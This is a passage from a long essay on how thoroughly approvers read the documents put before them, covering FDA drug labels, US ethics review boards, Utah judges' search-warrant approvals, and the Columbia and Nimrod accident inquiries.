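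Drug labels provide a more detailed example, with readers who are closer to professional approvers. The label is the official summary that doctors use when prescribing. Many people assume that the FDA writes it, but the manufacturer does, and the FDA reviews and approves it. The agency's own experts spend up to a year examining the trial data. Schwartz and Woloshin compared their reviews with what reached the public, and found several important omissions:

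- The label for Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients, warned that an unapproved higher dose damaged the kidneys. It did not mention that deaths had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose.
- The FDA's medical and statistical reviewers recommended against approving a stronger dose of the dementia drug Aricept, because its benefit fell short of the standard set in advance. The label did not tell doctors this.
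- The label for Abilify, as an additional treatment for depression, said that it was superior to a placebo but gave no figures. The average improvement over placebo was three points on a 60-point scale.

These cases don't establish why the labels omitted this information. FDA guidance advised manufacturers to give less detail about benefits in some circumstances, including when a drug's effects were typical of its class. But a company selling a drug with a small benefit has a reason to welcome that advice.

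A discloser can also hide a fact among many others. The Abilify advertisement listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, alongside headache and nausea. In the trials, 25% of patients on the drug had akathisia, compared with 4% on the placebo. Readers could not tell from the list that akathisia was the side effect to worry about.

Doctors could have found the missing facts in the FDA's public reviews, but those reviews typically run to hundreds of pages and are poorly organised and summarised. Few doctors would check one before writing a prescription, and the label gave them no particular reason to.

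A short document can include unfavourable facts if its writer chooses to include them. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a one-page facts box for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The box states that the two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. Schwartz and Woloshin hoped that the FDA's reviewers would eventually write such boxes for every new drug, and seven reviewers drafted some in a 2007 pilot. Under that plan, the people who had examined the evidence would have summarised it, instead of the company selling the drug.

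## Ethics committees and the time they give each study

Members of an institutional review board (IRB) who skim a research proposal put the study's volunteers at risk, whereas investors and patients who ignore a disclosure mostly put themselves at risk. Every US board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, though most members are scientists who work there. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, a board must consider whether a study minimises risk, selects participants fairly and tells them enough to decide. It can approve the study, require changes or reject it.

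### From submission to vote

Some of the most detailed national figures on these boards are three decades old. For *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491 of the Public Health Service Act*, Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) surveyed more than 2,000 chairs, members, staff, officials and researchers about the work of 491 boards, mostly in 1995.

A researcher submits a consent form, an application form and either the protocol (the full plan of the study), a summary of it or both. Staff check that nothing is missing, and often review the substance of the proposal too. In the survey, 61% of board administrators had done so during the year. Taylor, Currie and Kass (2008), in *A Study to Evaluate the Effect of Investigator Attendance on the Efficiency*, examined 125 files at Johns Hopkins and found signs of staff review before the committee stage in three-quarters of them.

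The proposal then takes one of three routes, depending mainly on its risk. Some research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt from board review, although under federal guidance someone other than the researcher should confirm the exemption. Certain studies with minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or a routine medical examination, get expedited review. One experienced member can approve these alone. Other studies go to the full board, which can act only when a majority of members are present, including at least one non-scientist. In one survey described by the National Academies, half of the boards took formal votes, and a quarter required unanimity.

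Most members never examine an expedited study. BYU's *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance* says that each meeting's agenda lists the expedited studies approved the month before, but members discuss them only if somebody has a question or comment.

In 1995, 58% of new studies went to a full board, 25% had expedited review and 17% were exempt. The balance can now be very different. *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (Feldman, Devine and Merrill, 2026) reports that, of the new submissions Boston University's medical campus finished reviewing in the third quarter of 2026, nine went to the full board, 32 had expedited review and 81 were exempt. These figures cover one campus in one quarter and don't establish a national trend, but federal rules have also expanded the exemptions since 1995.

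### Primary reviewers

Even at a full-board meeting, most voting members may not have read the file closely. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 80% of boards assigned each new study to one or two primary reviewers, who read it closely and presented their assessment to the rest. Only 58% routinely sent the full protocol to every member, while 94% sent every member the consent form.

When asked how they usually prepared, 36% of members said they reviewed most protocols in depth, 37% said they became generally familiar with them, 13% said they scanned them, and 9% said they referred to them during the meeting. These habits are self-reported, so actual preparation may have been less thorough.

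When the other members rely on the primary reviewer's presentation, it works like a compressed approval document. But the primary reviewer is a fellow board member rather than the researcher seeking approval, and the others can ask questions. This should reduce the risk that the writer hides bad news. It does not help if the primary reviewer misses a problem, because few of the others may have read the passage that contains it.

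Relias Media's *Full review vs. a primary reviewer system* describes a disagreement among people who run boards over whether every member should read every study in full. Sally Mateja, the coordinator at Murray State University in Kentucky, wanted all seven members to read everything because seven readers gave her a much deeper review than two. Her board had only 10 to 12 full-board studies a year. Thomas Ball, who had served on both types of board, preferred primary reviewers and thought that sending everyone every packet would leave nobody well prepared. With primary reviewers, he said, the other members would get the consent form and a summary and could "skip the other stuff". Penny Clark, an administrator in Nashville, had found that boards without primary reviewers focused less on safety because no one led the discussion.

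Clark's experience suggests that shared responsibility can weaken scrutiny even when everyone has the full document. A board can keep some of the benefit of several readers by naming more than one reviewer for each application. The University of Nebraska's medical centre (UNMC) assigns at least a primary and a secondary reviewer to each new application, and usually a non-scientist as well.

Primary reviewers may also shorten the meeting. At the less busy boards in the 1995 data, a new study took 9 minutes of meeting time with primary reviewers and 18.3 minutes without them. At the busier boards, primary reviewers made almost no difference, perhaps because discussions were already short.

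### How long a study gets

Bell and colleagues ranked the boards by workload and compared the busiest tenth with the least busy tenth. In the table, "initial review" means the first review of a new study.

| | Busiest tenth | Least busy tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of members | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Hours each member spent on board work in a year | 108 | 28 |
| Share of initial reviews in which the average member took part | 16% | 88% |
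| Meeting time per full-board initial review | 3 min | 21.3 min |
| Total working time per initial review | 7.1 hours | 14.9 hours |
| Members' share of that time | 26% | 47% |
| Administrative staff's share of that time | 49% | 7% |

One member in the survey praised a board for its efficiency because it handled about 40 studies a month in less than two hours. That leaves under three minutes for each study, which is very little time to discuss the risks of an experiment on people.

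Including preparation as well as meetings, members spent about 1.8 hours on each new study at the busiest boards and 7 hours at the least busy. If 16% of the 19.7 members at the busiest boards took part in a typical review, about three people spent some 35 minutes each, compared with about nine people spending 45 minutes each at the least busy boards. This is a rough calculation from averages, many of them based on members' recollections, and it mixes full-board studies with easier ones. But it suggests that proposals at busy boards got less time mainly because fewer members read them, and that each reader spent only slightly less time.

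Some of the review also happens in letters and at later meetings. The Johns Hopkins studies went through an average of 1.8 meetings and 5.6 letters or emails before approval. When one of the Johns Hopkins boards began inviting researchers to its meetings, the average time to approval fell from 114 days to 70. However, a comparison of boards that invited researchers with boards that didn't found no difference, so attendance may not have been the cause.

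Universities sometimes decide in advance how much time a review should take. In its workload allowances, the University of Exeter (2021) suggested one hour for every four low- or medium-risk applications and one hour for every two high-risk applications reviewed outside a meeting. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a reviewer can read about 7,100 words in half an hour, roughly the length of the longest consent form in the stroke trial. Reading a form that long in full would leave no time for the protocol.

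### What happens when boards are busy

A board with too much work can spend less time on each study, make researchers wait longer, or give more of the work to staff. The 1995 figures are consistent with boards spending less time on each study and giving more work to staff, but they compare different boards at one time, so they do not show what happens when one board's workload rises.

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 clinical trials that five University of California campuses approved in 2014. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff had professional certification. Three of the 15 committees produced 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews, although they handled only 30% of the studies. Extra reviews by other bodies, such as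 biosafety committees, also caused delays.

Median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the project to 62 in the third, while the campuses were getting monthly feedback on their data. Some of that fall may not be real, because the analysis included only trials approved by the end of the year and so would have left out a trial submitted in September if its review was slow. Even a real fall would not show whether the boards had become better organised or less careful. Caligiuri and colleagues did not define the quality of a review, and they warned that a rapid analysis of risks and benefits is not necessarily a good one.

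Boards also differ in how they divide the work between staff and members. The health economist Margaret Byrne found that at some institutions staff spent a third as much time reviewing protocols as members did, while at others they spent 12 times as much (Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability*). Members at high-volume institutions spent about a third less time on each protocol than members elsewhere. Given these differences, Byrne thought it unlikely that everyone was doing the job well, but could not tell who was doing it badly.

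Relying heavily on staff does not necessarily weaken review, since a full-time specialist who sees hundreds of protocols may notice a missing safeguard that a visiting professor would overlook. But it means that someone else has already decided which problems deserve the approver's attention.

### Whether faster reviews are worse

In June 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that the effectiveness of review boards was in jeopardy and called for widespread reform. It complained that boards reviewed too much, too quickly. In a companion report, it also criticized 12 low-volume boards, describing them as often isolated, underfunded and unable to provide training. Some relied on one staff member with conflicting roles. More hours per study may therefore partly reflect inexperience.

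Bell and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion in the same month. Only 4% of members thought a heavy workload might be reducing the quality of their reviews, and 98% of chairs agreed that their board protected research subjects. But people can misjudge their own thoroughness, just as readers of the longest stroke-trial form overestimated how well informed they were.

Researchers whose work the boards had reviewed were slightly less positive about the reviews. 39% said the initial review had strengthened the protection of subjects in their study, 60% said it had made no difference and 1% said it had weakened it. Boards required many changes, and a third of them approved no protocol as submitted that year. About 49% of researchers whose studies went to a full board modified them, compared with 24% of those whose studies had expedited review. Full boards may find more problems,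 or riskier studies may just have more of them.

The changes a committee requires do not always make a study safer. The problem that committee chairs reported most often with consent forms was technical or unclear language. Charles Lidz, a psychiatry professor who has studied committees' deliberations, thinks committees give too much attention to such wording. In Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, he said he was not sure an 18-page consent form protected anybody.

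Lidz and his colleagues recorded 20 meetings at 10 academic medical centres, covering 104 applications, and checked whether members discussed each of the criteria in the federal rules (Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*). Members discussed informed consent in all but 2% of cases, but they left gaps on other criteria. One reviewer interviewed for the project said the board largely accepted the science of studies funded by the National Institutes of Health because many good minds had already examined it. That may be a sensible use of time, but a flaw the funder missed could then pass through a second review without anybody looking for it.

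Recordings do not capture what members or staff settled before the meeting. A short discussion may also mean only that the proposal was simple, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out. The same article warns that a few voices often dominate because of their authority, expertise or personality, so an attendance list does not show how many people contributed. In Bell and colleagues' survey, between 5% and 15% of members, depending on the topic, said they deferred to colleagues who knew more about it.

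Superficial features of an application can also influence board members. A researcher who recorded board meetings for a year told Inside Higher Ed about an applicant whose misuse of the word "principal" had irritated a member. Spelling mistakes could make a board doubt an applicant's competence. If so, a short, well-edited proposal might make the applicant seem competent, whatever the quality of the study.

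A more direct test is to send boards a proposal they ought to reject. GAO investigators did this in an undercover operation they reported in 2009. They invented a medical device and submitted a protocol for testing it to three independent boards, meaning boards with no ties to organisations that conduct or sponsor research. One board approved the protocol and later ceased operations. Unlike almost all the other evidence on these boards, this test had a known right answer, but it did not measure reading time, and three boards are too few to estimate how often boards approve such proposals.

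Researchers have usually measured things that are easier to count. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* examined 198 papers on ethics review. Of these, 74% covered administrative processes and 4% studied the people who took part in research.

Federal oversight has a similar gap. The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees boards, check whether boards follow the regulations, but GAO found that neither had assessed how well boards protect research participants. GAO recommended that they look for ways to assess this, possibly with mock protocols. Speakers at a resulting webinar, OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), still offered no validated measure.

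Injury counts are a poor measure of how well a board reviews studies. Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the company Advarra, explained at the webinar that volunteers can be harmed after an excellent review and unharmed after a terrible one. Other speakers described sending experienced reviewers to observe meetings. This seems more promising because the observers can examine the board's reasoning, although members may behave better with visitors in the room.

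### Too much review of low-risk studies

Some critics think boards waste effort on studies that hardly need review. The rules allowed boards to exempt or expedite certain types of research, but in 1995 between 25% and 77% of boards, depending on the type, routinely reviewed it more rigorously than required. For research on nail and hair clippings, 85% of the busier boards routinely used expedited review, compared with only 65% of the less busy ones.

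The HHS inspector general had warned about overload but shared part of this criticism. According to CancerNetwork, a later report from the office found that boards gave too much attention to duties of "questionable protective value", while many institutions gave low priority to the continuing review of approved research. The revised Common Rule has since removed the requirement for periodic re-review of certain minimal-risk studies.

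Boards that exempted or expedited more studies spent less time on each one. Among the busier boards, those that used these routes more than average spent 4.9 hours on each initial review, compared with 8.1 hours at the others. Among the less busy boards, the figures were 11.4 and 16.1 hours. But the savings may be smaller than they look. *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* describes a study in which expedited reviews cost more on average than full-board ones. Jeremy Sugarman, one of the researchers, attributed this to the rule that the chair or a designated member must do expedited reviews, which means that people whose time costs more do the work.

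It is also unclear whether boards spend the time saved by shorter review routes on riskier research. In 1995, busier boards were more likely to expedite most types of eligible study, but the busiest tenth spent the least meeting time on each study that went to the full board. Those boards had far more studies to review, though, so they might have spent even less time on each one without the shorter routes. To show that the routes help, researchers would need to follow the same board before and after it adopted them and count the faults it found in high-risk studies.

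The argument for sorting studies by risk is still strong, because a board that spends 20 minutes on a study of nail clippings has 20 minutes less for a trial of an experimental drug. But the sorting has to happen before anyone reads the study closely, often based on a short form the researcher filled in. If the form makes a risky study look routine, one person may approve it, and the rest of the board may see only its title in a list.

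### One board for many sites

A study at several hospitals used to go to several boards. In 1995, 23% of protocols had more than one review and 7% had at least three. Since 2020, federal rules have required a single board for most research that HHS supports at more than one US institution, and in 2022 the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the trials it regulates. Meanwhile, independent boards went from reviewing 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO.

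IFP, a think tank, argues that commercial ethics boards develop more expertise than university boards, which may see a particular kind of complex trial only once a year. It also considers commercial boards less exposed to pressure from powerful researchers. Some policymakers worry that these boards will want to complete as many reviews as possible because they earn money from them.

Using one board also removes a second chance to catch a mistake. If two boards each had, say, a 30% chance of noticing a flaw and worked independently, there would be a 51% chance that at least one noticed it. Real boards are not fully independent, since they read the same protocol and may trust the same funder. A single board would still have to be much more thorough to do as well as two independent ones, though a specialist board might be.

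The available figures on independent boards do not show how thoroughly they review each study. Advarra's *Advancing Patient Impact Through IRB Expertise, Collaboration, and Purpose-Driven Work* reports that the company reviews more than 36,000 new US site submissions a year, and that its first decision on a protocol takes an average of five days once it has the required materials. Advarra also promises that speed never compromises rigour, but does not report how many flaws its reviewers find or miss.

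## Search warrant applications approved in minutes

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined more than 33,000 search warrant applications in Utah, where judges approve written applications on a screen. Software records when the judge opened each application and when they decided, and researchers can count the words. These records are better evidence than members' own recollections, which supply much of the evidence on ethics committees. Like ethics committee members, judges resemble AI approvers more closely than trial volunteers or shoppers do.

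American police generally need a warrant to search a home, and often to take a driver's blood or obtain someone's phone records. The officer applies with a sworn written statement (an affidavit), and the judge must decide whether it shows probable cause, which is reasonable grounds to believe someone has committed a crime and the search will find evidence of it. The person the police want to search almost never knows about the application, so they can't dispute it. In the podcast interview *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (Proof Over Precedent, 2026), Thorley said judges should refuse an application that doesn't show probable cause, contradicts itself or gives a false address.

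In Utah, an officer requests a warrant by filling in an online template. A prosecutor or senior officer sometimes checks the request first, but the rules do not require it, according to the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in the state. The on-call judge then gets an alert by text or email, at any hour. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune, in *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018), that the judge clicks a green thumbs-up to approve the warrant or a red thumbs-down to reject it. He said he usually spent five to ten minutes on the documents before signing.

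### How the researchers measured review time

The state's public safety department supplied the times, accurate to the second, when an officer submitted each application, when a judge first opened it, and when the judge made a decision. The researchers downloaded each warrant by hand from the courts' database, which forbids automated downloading. Software converted the page images into text and counted the words, and a language model picked out the passages that gave the facts of the case. The researchers then used identification numbers to match each warrant's text to its times.

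The data cover 33,465 applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The researchers could get the text of only the approved applications, so they do not know how long the rejected ones were.

| Decision | Applications | Fastest tenth took less than | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
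| All, including withdrawn | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

The times are in minutes and seconds, and the averages leave out 17 reviews that apparently lasted more than two and a half days. Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open a file expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Judges also have to give a reason for a denial but not for an approval, which may account for some of the extra time. When a judge approves an application, the system has already filled in most of the warrant.

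Review times and approval rates varied widely among judges. Most had a median review time of between two and four minutes, but a few had medians of about one minute, and in one district the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Each additional year on the bench was associated with reviews about 13 seconds shorter. The researchers could not tell whether experienced judges had become more efficient or less careful.

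### Whether judges had time to read the files

The median approved affidavit was 979 words long. At the average reading speed Brysbaert estimated, reading it would take just over four minutes, but the median approval took less than three. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared each file's length with its review time and found that, even at 650 words a minute, many files were too long for the judge to have read in full. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

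But a judge doesn't need to read every word, because affidavits contain template text and a description of the officer's career, known as the "hero statement". The median length of the factual part was 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read at average speed. In a typical case, a judge who went straight to the facts could read them all and have almost a minute left to think. There is strong evidence that judges skip parts of the file, but it does not show that they skip the parts that matter in a typical approval.

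The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmitted applications. The median review of these warrants took 43 seconds, and the median factual section was 438 words long. That implies a reading speed of about 600 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking, based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification.

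Judges suggested several innocent explanations for short reviews, and the researchers tested three of them by removing the relevant files:

- **Simple cases.** Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are short and very similar to one another. Without them, the median approval time rose by only 21 seconds.
- **Second attempts.** A judge who has already rejected an application may need to check only the correction. Without resubmissions, the median rose by three seconds.
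- **Near-copies.** Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune that officers sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene, with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. When the researchers removed every file that closely matched another, the median fell by 12 seconds.

These explanations do not account for the typical three-minute review. Near-copies could explain many of the fastest reviews, since about half of the 1,863 files closely matched another affidavit. However, the match could be with any file in the data, so the judge may not have recently read the other one. Shaughnessy also noted that an officer may have discussed the case with the judge by phone beforehand, which the timestamps would not show. Judges told the researchers that such conversations were relatively rare.

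### Longer files and reading time

The correlation between a file's word count and the time judges took to review it was only 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the factual sections alone it was 0.066. If judges read every file at the same speed, a file twice as long would take twice as long to review. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that the relationship between length and review time was "extremely weak", which suggested "a perfunctory reading".

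This figure may understate the relationship. Some files stayed open for many hours, probably because the judge was doing something else, and a few such outliers can hide a pattern in the rest. The medians for applications involving a single type of crime show a clearer pattern.

| Type of crime | Median length | Median approval time |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 words | 1:58 |
| Property | 1,149 words | 3:22 |
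| Violent | 1,190 words | 3:17 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 words | 3:49 |

Vice applications were about twice as long as motor vehicle ones and took almost twice as long to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues put more weight on how little approval times varied among the other types of crime. Judges may also spend longer on more serious or complicated crimes, whatever the length of the file.

The researchers used regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to account for the type of crime, the district and the judge's background. Each additional 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. That rate is closer to scanning than to careful reading, so an officer who adds three pages to an affidavit can't count on the judge reading them closely.

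The study does not establish that judges would examine shorter affidavits more thoroughly. Nobody randomly assigned long and short versions of the same application, and officers presumably write more when a case is complicated. A judge given a shorter file might read all of it or might approve it even faster. Jim Greiner, who hosts Proof Over Precedent and usually runs randomised experiments, praised the study for showing how much researchers can learn without establishing causes.

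### Mistakes in approved warrants

Short reading times matter mainly if hurried judges miss problems. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approvals and found that most were justified, but several had very weak grounds. One judge allowed police to take DNA from two people in a car because officers had found a stolen gun under a seat. The affidavit did not explain what the DNA would help to prove.

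The researchers also read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. In one, approved in 39 seconds, the officer had entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the field for the place to be searched. The judge approved that wording, which didn't name an owner, so the warrant as written covered anybody's rose gold iPhone. The mistake was probably harmless, but a careful reader would have caught it.

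These examples show that judges miss visible flaws, but they don't show how often. The researchers did not report an error rate or compare fast approvals with slow ones. They knew the review times of the 40 warrants before reading the warrants, which may have made them more critical. They also had no independent standard for how long a review should take or how many applications deserved approval. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, acknowledged the missing standard but still found the results concerning.

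Later checks catch few bad warrants. A defendant can challenge a warrant in court, but several judges told Utah's court administrator that they had never seen such a challenge. If the police search an innocent person's home and find nothing, there may be no court case in which to challenge the warrant. Judges also rarely learn whether the searches they approved found anything, so they get little feedback on their decisions.

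### The Utah judiciary's objections

In April 2026 the Utah Judiciary disputed the study in a statement to KSL NewsRadio, reported in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had told the researchers about inaccurate data and problems with their methods almost a year before publication, and that they chose not to make its suggested corrections. Its own data showed that judges spent an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

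That average is compatible with a median of three minutes. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The study's average was about nine minutes. Similarly, in earlier data that The Salt Lake Tribune reported in 2018, the average was about eight minutes even though judges approved nearly 60% of warrants in less than three. The judiciary's statement gave no median and did not identify the inaccuracies, so it is difficult to judge how much they matter.

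De Figueiredo and colleagues discussed one possible error in their review times. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out during a review, which might have restarted the clock and made the review look shorter than it was. The researchers found no evidence of this, but conceded that their version of the data would probably not show it.

A 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues makes it less likely that the short times are only a software fault. Observers watched 84 warrant proceedings, and the median length was two minutes and 12 seconds. Some of the Utah times probably also overstate how long judges spent on review, because the clock keeps running when a judge opens a file and then takes a phone call.

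### Asking judges for written reasons

Before the study appeared, the Libertas Institute and Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers had proposed making judges explain their approvals, and Brian King, a Democratic state representative, planned to sponsor a bill. Judges would have to highlight, copy or write down the part of the application that established probable cause. Judges currently have to explain denials but not approvals, so the change would also remove one small incentive to approve.

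The courts objected to the proposal. Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that critics should look at whether judges approve warrants without probable cause, not how quickly judges approve them, and that the courts had seen no sign of improper approvals. Shaughnessy called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". Steven Burton, of the defence lawyers' association, replied that a judge who approves a valid warrant without reading it carefully is right only by chance.

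The proposal would probably stop judges from approving files without looking at them. But a judge could still copy one convincing paragraph and miss a contradiction two pages later, because the task is to find support for the search, not reasons to refuse it. Judges might also start pasting in the same sentence every time.

De Figueiredo and colleagues also suggest that courts randomly audit judges' decisions, show judges how long their reviews take and tell them what the searches found. The judges they spoke to were shocked that anyone approved a warrant in under a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend. The researchers advise against a compulsory minimum time, because officers would have to wait longer and judges might still read no more than they do now. An audit could also help settle the dispute with the courts, because a second judge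 would have to say whether the first should have approved the warrant.

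## Columbia and Nimrod: a short briefing and a long safety case that both failed

Nobody routinely reviews a Utah judge's approvals, but after a fatal accident, official investigators can spend months reconstructing what the approvers knew. Two such inquiries found serious faults in approval documents. One was a short briefing about the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, and the other was a long safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire in 2006.

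The approvers in both cases were experienced managers and engineers who could question the people who did the analysis, and their organisations wanted to keep flying. They resemble executives at an AI company more closely than judges or trial volunteers do. But investigators studied these approvals because people had died, so the two cases can't show how often short briefings or long safety cases fail.

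### The foam that hit Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Over the next 16 days, NASA's managers had to decide whether the strike had endangered the crew. In effect, they approved a normal return without anyone inspecting the wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

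Engineers from NASA and its contractors, including Boeing, formed a team to assess the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they relied on Crater, a mathematical model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The tests behind the model had used projectiles of no more than 3 cubic inches. The engineers' larger estimate of the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. The Board later estimated it at about 1,200 cubic inches, or about 400 times as much.

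Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests and because it did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. The first reason holds only if a pattern found with tiny projectiles also applies to a piece of foam hundreds of times larger. Anyone judging the engineers' conclusion therefore needed to know about the difference in size.

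### How the warning about size disappeared

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room. They used slides from Boeing, one of which was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Engineers call a model conservative if it tends to overestimate damage, so the title was reassuring.

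The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included an analysis of this slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information. Tufte noted that the slide's title referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage. The slide arranged 11 simple sentences in six levels of importance. The last line compared the size of the ramp, the part of the tank's insulation that had broken off, with the size of the test piece: "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". Readers had to calculate for themselves that the foam was 640 times the volume of the test piece. Tufte suggested a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

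An hour later, McCormack summarised the findings for the senior managers running the flight, without showing them the slides. The table shows the size comparison at each stage, from the original tests to the official minutes of that meeting.

| Stage | Information about the foam's size |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches |
| Engineers' analysis | Foam of up to 1,920 cubic inches |
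| Boeing's slide | Both volumes, on the last line |
| Engineers' 40-minute briefing | The slides, plus spoken warnings about the size difference and other uncertainties |
| McCormack's three-minute item | "A lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, but nothing about the model's limits |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam strike |

McCormack told the managers that the tiles might have significant damage but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, took this to mean there was no catastrophic damage and that NASA might have to replace some tiles after landing. McCormack agreed. When he began to describe how large the damaged area might be, Ham asked whether it would still only need repairs, and he said yes. The Board noted that nobody asked a technical question or requested a written technical paper.

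The managers therefore based their decision on something even shorter than the slide. The slide also circulated by email, and Tufte's analysis explains how someone could misread it, but nobody tested whether a clearer version would have changed the managers' minds.

The slide also dealt only with tiles, so even a perfect version would have left out the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, where the fatal hole was. For those panels, the engineers used a similar model based on tests with ice. The model predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that the foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this assumption, but they did no further analysis of the panels and never fully explained the uncertainty to the managers.

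### What else went wrong at NASA

The Board criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers, but it traced the accident to much broader problems. Debris had damaged the shuttle on every previous flight, and managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004. The day after Columbia's launch, before any analysis had started, they were telling colleagues that the strike posed no safety issue.

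The engineers wanted military satellites or ground telescopes to photograph the wing. NASA staff made three requests for pictures, but Ham stopped the effort on 22 January after finding no official "requirement" for the pictures. The engineers then had to show that they were essential, which was difficult without knowing how bad the damage was. The Board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof by asking engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

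The day before their briefing, the engineers discussed adding a slide about their need for pictures. They had room for it, but managers had already turned down the request, so they left it out. A longer document would not have fixed that omission, because the engineers no longer expected anyone to act on the information.

The managers had some awareness of the danger, because Lambert Austin, a senior NASA manager, had told Ham by email that foam could cause damage leading to structural failure during re-entry. The engineers concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety problem. A full technical paper might have reached the same conclusion, but its readers could have examined the reasoning. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before, and nobody consulted the more experienced Boeing staff in California who might have questioned its use.

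Ham had said during the flight that there was not much anyone could do about the damage. But the Board described rescue and repair plans that might have brought the crew home, so a more thorough review could have been worthwhile.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire-suppression system.

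The risk to the Nimrod came from design changes made between 1969 and 1989, and the aircraft's safety case should have identified it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

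Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led that inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Both groups included Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. BAE Systems had therefore listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but had not properly assessed it.

The project team and QinetiQ signed off the work anyway. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave them the impression that the job was complete and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. The project team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives had not read any of them.

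The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that Baber, the team's former leader, told the inquest that the analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and that the grade should have been higher. Unread pages were only part of the problem, because the team eventually considered the right hazard and misjudged it. That could also have happened with a short safety case.

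### Why the extra pages did not help

In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Many of the cases were too long and repetitive, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or give the report a "thud factor". They treated minor hazards as thoroughly as catastrophic ones, so the main dangers did not stand out. For older aircraft, they often consisted of decades-old design records and ignored the effects of age.

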